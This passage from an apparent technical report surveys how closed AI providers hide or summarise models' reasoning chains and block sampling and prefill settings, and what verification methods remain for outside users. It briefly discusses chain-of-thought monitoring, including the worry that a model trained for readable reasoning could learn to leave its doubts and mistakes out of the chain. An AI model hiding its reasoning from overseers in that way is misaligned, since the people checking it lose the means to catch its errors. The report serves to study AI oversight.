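| Models that can't turn the hidden reasoning off | Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and others | GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol and others | All Gemini 3 models |

The length of the hidden chain is worth recording. In Pandey and colleagues' tests, chain length combined with stated confidence predicted right answers about as well as their word-counting method did, but they had only summaries for the models that hid their chains. The hidden chain's token count might be a better signal than the summary's length because it measures the chain itself.

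It is less clear whether developers can get token probabilities for the answer. Anthropic's guide doesn't mention them. OpenAI's sample response has a field for them, but the field is empty. For Gemini, *vertex gemini api*, a third-party reference, lists a setting that returns the probabilities of up to 20 candidate tokens at each position, but doesn't show which models accept it. Even where these probabilities are available, they cover only the answer, and its tokens tend to have high probabilities whether or not the answer is right.

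### Settings and edits that the providers block

Several of the methods need to change how a model generates text, or change the text itself, and the newest commercial models restrict both.

Anthropic's models since Opus 4.7 return an error if a request changes the temperature or the other sampling settings. From the API version of 21 October 2026, any request that includes these settings fails, on every model. Claude's output still varies between requests, so developers can sample several answers. But in Ye and colleagues' CoT Entropy, the judge writes its critiques at a high temperature, which current Claude models don't allow. Google's *Gemini 3 デベロッパー ガイド* (Gemini 3 Developer Guide) strongly recommends leaving the temperature at its default of 1.0, although developers can change it.

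Claude models from 4.6 onwards also reject prefilled answers, in which the developer writes the opening and the model continues it. Prefilling would have let a developer cut a written solution after step 1 and sample several versions of step 2. A developer can still paste the partial solution into the question and ask Claude to finish it. But Claude then treats the solution as part of the question and reasons afresh about it, so the result shows less about how Claude would have continued its own work.

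Developers can't edit the hidden reasoning. If a developer puts text into an omitted thinking block, Anthropic's server ignores it and uses the encrypted copy. On the newest Claude models, changing an earlier message can make the request fail, and from GPT-6.2 onwards OpenAI drops the reasoning that follows the change. Outsiders therefore can't repeat Jia and Mu's planted-error experiments on these hidden chains.

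Asking the model to write out its reasoning in the answer may not work either. Anthropic warns that several recent Claude models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, may refuse requests to reproduce their internal reasoning.

Some models let developers turn off the hidden reasoning, though the strongest models don't. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Opus 5 allow this at all but the two highest effort settings, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has a "none" setting. If the prompt then asks for steps, the steps in the answer are the only ones the model writes, as in the early chain-of-thought experiments. A checker can see every step the model wrote, but the reasoning is probably worse because the model can't try an approach and abandon it before answering.

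### What open-weight models add

Someone who downloads a model such as DeepSeek, Kimi, Qwen or gpt-oss and runs it on their own hardware can inspect everything it computes, including the raw chain of thought, the attention weights, the hidden states and the probability of every token, even those it didn't choose. They can also stop it after any step, change the text and let it continue.

Many people use these models through a hosting company, which may return only the text, so public weights help only people who run the models themselves. The largest models also need far more hardware than most research groups have, which is probably one reason methods that use internal states have mostly been tested on models with about 30 billion parameters or fewer. Their results may not hold for models many times that size.

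An open-weight model can also check a closed model's output, for example as a process reward model, but it can't recover the closed model's uncertainty. A program can run Claude's solution through Qwen to get a probability for every token, but those probabilities measure how predictable the text is to Qwen.

The next table lists the main types of method. Users can run all of them on an open-weight model they control, so the last column covers only closed models.

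| Method | What it needs | With Claude, GPT or Gemini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement between answers, stated confidence | Answers only | Yes |
| Solver, proof assistant or step judge | Steps written out, in the chain or in the answer | Yes, on the answer |
| Conformal filter | Answers, plus past answers that people have checked | Yes |
| Counting words of doubt and checking | Raw chain or summary | Yes, on the summary |
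| Search for contradictions in the reasoning | Raw chain | Only on the summary |
| Token probability of the answer | Token probabilities | Depends on the provider and model |
| Token probability or entropy of each step | Raw chain and token probabilities | No |
| Resampling or editing a step | Raw chain that the user can cut and continue | No |
| Uncertainty heads, changes to embeddings, computational graphs | Internal states | No |

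The methods that users can't apply to closed models are mostly those that estimate the model's own uncertainty at each step. Methods that check whether an argument is sound are much less affected, because they need only the text of an argument.

### What a summary can lose

Anthropic states that its summaries preserve the key ideas of the reasoning. That is enough for a developer who wants to know roughly how Claude approached a task, but checking each step requires more detail, including the exact numbers and every premise.

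Suppose a raw chain for the running example reads: "x/(3x−7) = 3/5. Wait, the question has 2/5. So 5x = 6x − 14, I think. Then x = 14." A summary might be "I cross-multiplied and solved the equation to get x = 14." This summary omits the equations, so a solver has nothing to check. It also omits "I think", which a method that counts words of doubt would have used. Omitting the withdrawn 3/5 could help, because a crude contradiction checker would have flagged it.

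A summary can also add faults that the chain didn't have:

- If it drops the word "suppose" from a refuted assumption, two sound steps become a contradiction.
- If it leaves out a premise, a valid step looks ungrounded.
- If the summariser sees the question, it might copy the fraction correctly as 2/5 but keep the faulty chain's x = 5. A judge would then blame the algebra for an error that began with the copying.

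The same problem affects Santano's example of a reasoning reversal, which came from a Gemini summary. The model may have reversed itself at the last moment, or the summary may have left out a final step in which the model changed its mind. An outsider can't tell which.

The sample summaries in the providers' own guides differ a great deal. Anthropic's example asks for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, and the summary gives every step of the calculation:

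- 1071 = 2 × 462 + 147
- 462 = 3 × 147 + 21
- 147 = 7 × 21 + 0

A program could check all three lines and confirm the answer, 21. Google's example, which solves x² + 4x + 4 = 0, includes a rejected attempt (the factors 1 and 4, which add up to 5) and several checks of the solution, x = −2. OpenAI's example asks for the capital of France. Its summary includes a remark that the question is straightforward and the idea of adding a hint of the city's charm to the reply. It contains no inference to check, though the question hardly needs one. The companies chose these easy questions as illustrations, so the examples don't show how much of a 30,000-token chain would remain visible to users.

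The measurements so far are indirect. In Pandey and colleagues' tests, the hedge-to-verify ratio worked slightly less well for models that supplied summaries than for models that supplied full chains. The gap may come from the models rather than their summaries, because semantic entropy, which doesn't use the chain, also performed worse by almost the same amount.

In the same study, Claude and Gemini both supplied summaries, but about half of Claude's answers came without expressions of doubt, compared with almost none of Gemini's. This large difference could easily reflect how the two summarisers write. If a provider changed its summariser, a detector tuned on the old summaries could stop working even if the model stayed the same.

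A direct test would compare each summary with the reasoning chain it summarises, but for closed models only the provider can do this. Researchers could approximate the test with an open-weight model by having a second model summarise its visible chains, then running the same checker on the chains and the summaries.

### Checks that work without the raw chain

The most useful step is to ask the model for a solution that users can check in the answer itself. The prompt can ask for one claim per line, with each claim's premises and any background assumptions. This shouldn't run into Anthropic's refusals, because it requests an argument written for the reader rather than a transcript of the hidden reasoning. Hu and colleagues' LogicTrack prompts models this way, including closed ones such as GPT-5-nano.

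As the previous section explained, whether such a solution is sound doesn't depend on how the model found it. But its steps are a poor guide to how uncertain the model was, because the model may have written them after settling on the answer, and any uncertainty probably appeared only in the hidden chain of thought.

Users can estimate a model's uncertainty by sampling several answers from any provider, but they pay for each hidden chain in full. Gemini 4 Carbon costs $20 per million output tokens from December 2026, according to Real Python, and thinking tokens are billed at that rate. If a hard question takes 20,000 of them, one answer costs about 40 cents and a vote among ten costs about $4. Del and colleagues found that two chains with stated confidence beat eight without it, and two would cost about 80 cents here. They tested open-weight models, however, so the result may not carry over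 to closed ones.

Users can test some answers directly, without trusting the model's reasoning. They can run code against tests, check a Lean proof with the kernel, or substitute x = 14 into the original fraction. However, code can pass a weak set of tests and still be wrong.

For agents, the best evidence is often the record of what they did. When Claude or GPT uses a tool that runs on the developer's side, the command and its result pass through the developer's program, so the developer can keep both in full even when the full reasoning is unavailable. A checker can then treat the record as given and compare the agent's claims with it, much as it would compare step 1 of the running example with the question.

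Several recent Claude models also write short progress updates between tool calls. In Anthropic's example, an agent looking for a login bug writes that the retry path "never refreshes the expired token" and that it will edit auth.py. It requests that edit in the next block. A checker can use the record to confirm that the agent had read the relevant code and that the update describes it correctly.

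The text of these updates that reaches the developer is again a summary. Claude writes at most one update before each tool call and can skip it. Anthropic adds that the models write fewer updates at higher effort and in long chains of tool calls, where a checker would need them most. A tool record also shows what an agent did but not why. An agent that opens the right file by luck leaves the same record as one that worked out where the bug was.

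### Why providers hide the chain, and the case for showing it

Anthropic says it returns summaries to prevent misuse, and that leaving out even the summary lets the answer start to arrive sooner. OpenAI describes its rules for dropping reasoning items as a safeguard against distillation, which means training another model on the outputs of a stronger one. A raw chain would be especially valuable for this because it shows how the model reached its answer. When OpenAI released o1 in 2024, it also argued that a hidden chain is easier to monitor, because the company doesn't have to make the reasoning fit for users to read and can leave it untrained for style or policy.

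That last argument matters for the methods in this report because they check the chain for doubts and mistakes, which a model might learn to leave out if developers trained its chain to look good to readers. Hiding the chain could therefore keep it more informative, but only for the company that can read it.

One argument for access is that all three companies charge for the hidden tokens, yet customers can see only how many there were, not what they contained. The companies also recognise that reading the reasoning is useful. Google, for example, advises developers to look at the thinking process to find where a model may have gone astray. A summary is often good enough for that, but not for checking each step or measuring doubt. Users who need to rely on an answer currently have to trust the provider or do without the answer.

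A provider could give users something to inspect without showing the full chain. It could return token probabilities for the answer, although these also help anyone training a copy of the model. It could also run a process reward model or an uncertainty head on the hidden chain and return only the scores. Outsiders would still have to trust the provider's checker, but they could test how well its scores predict correct answers.
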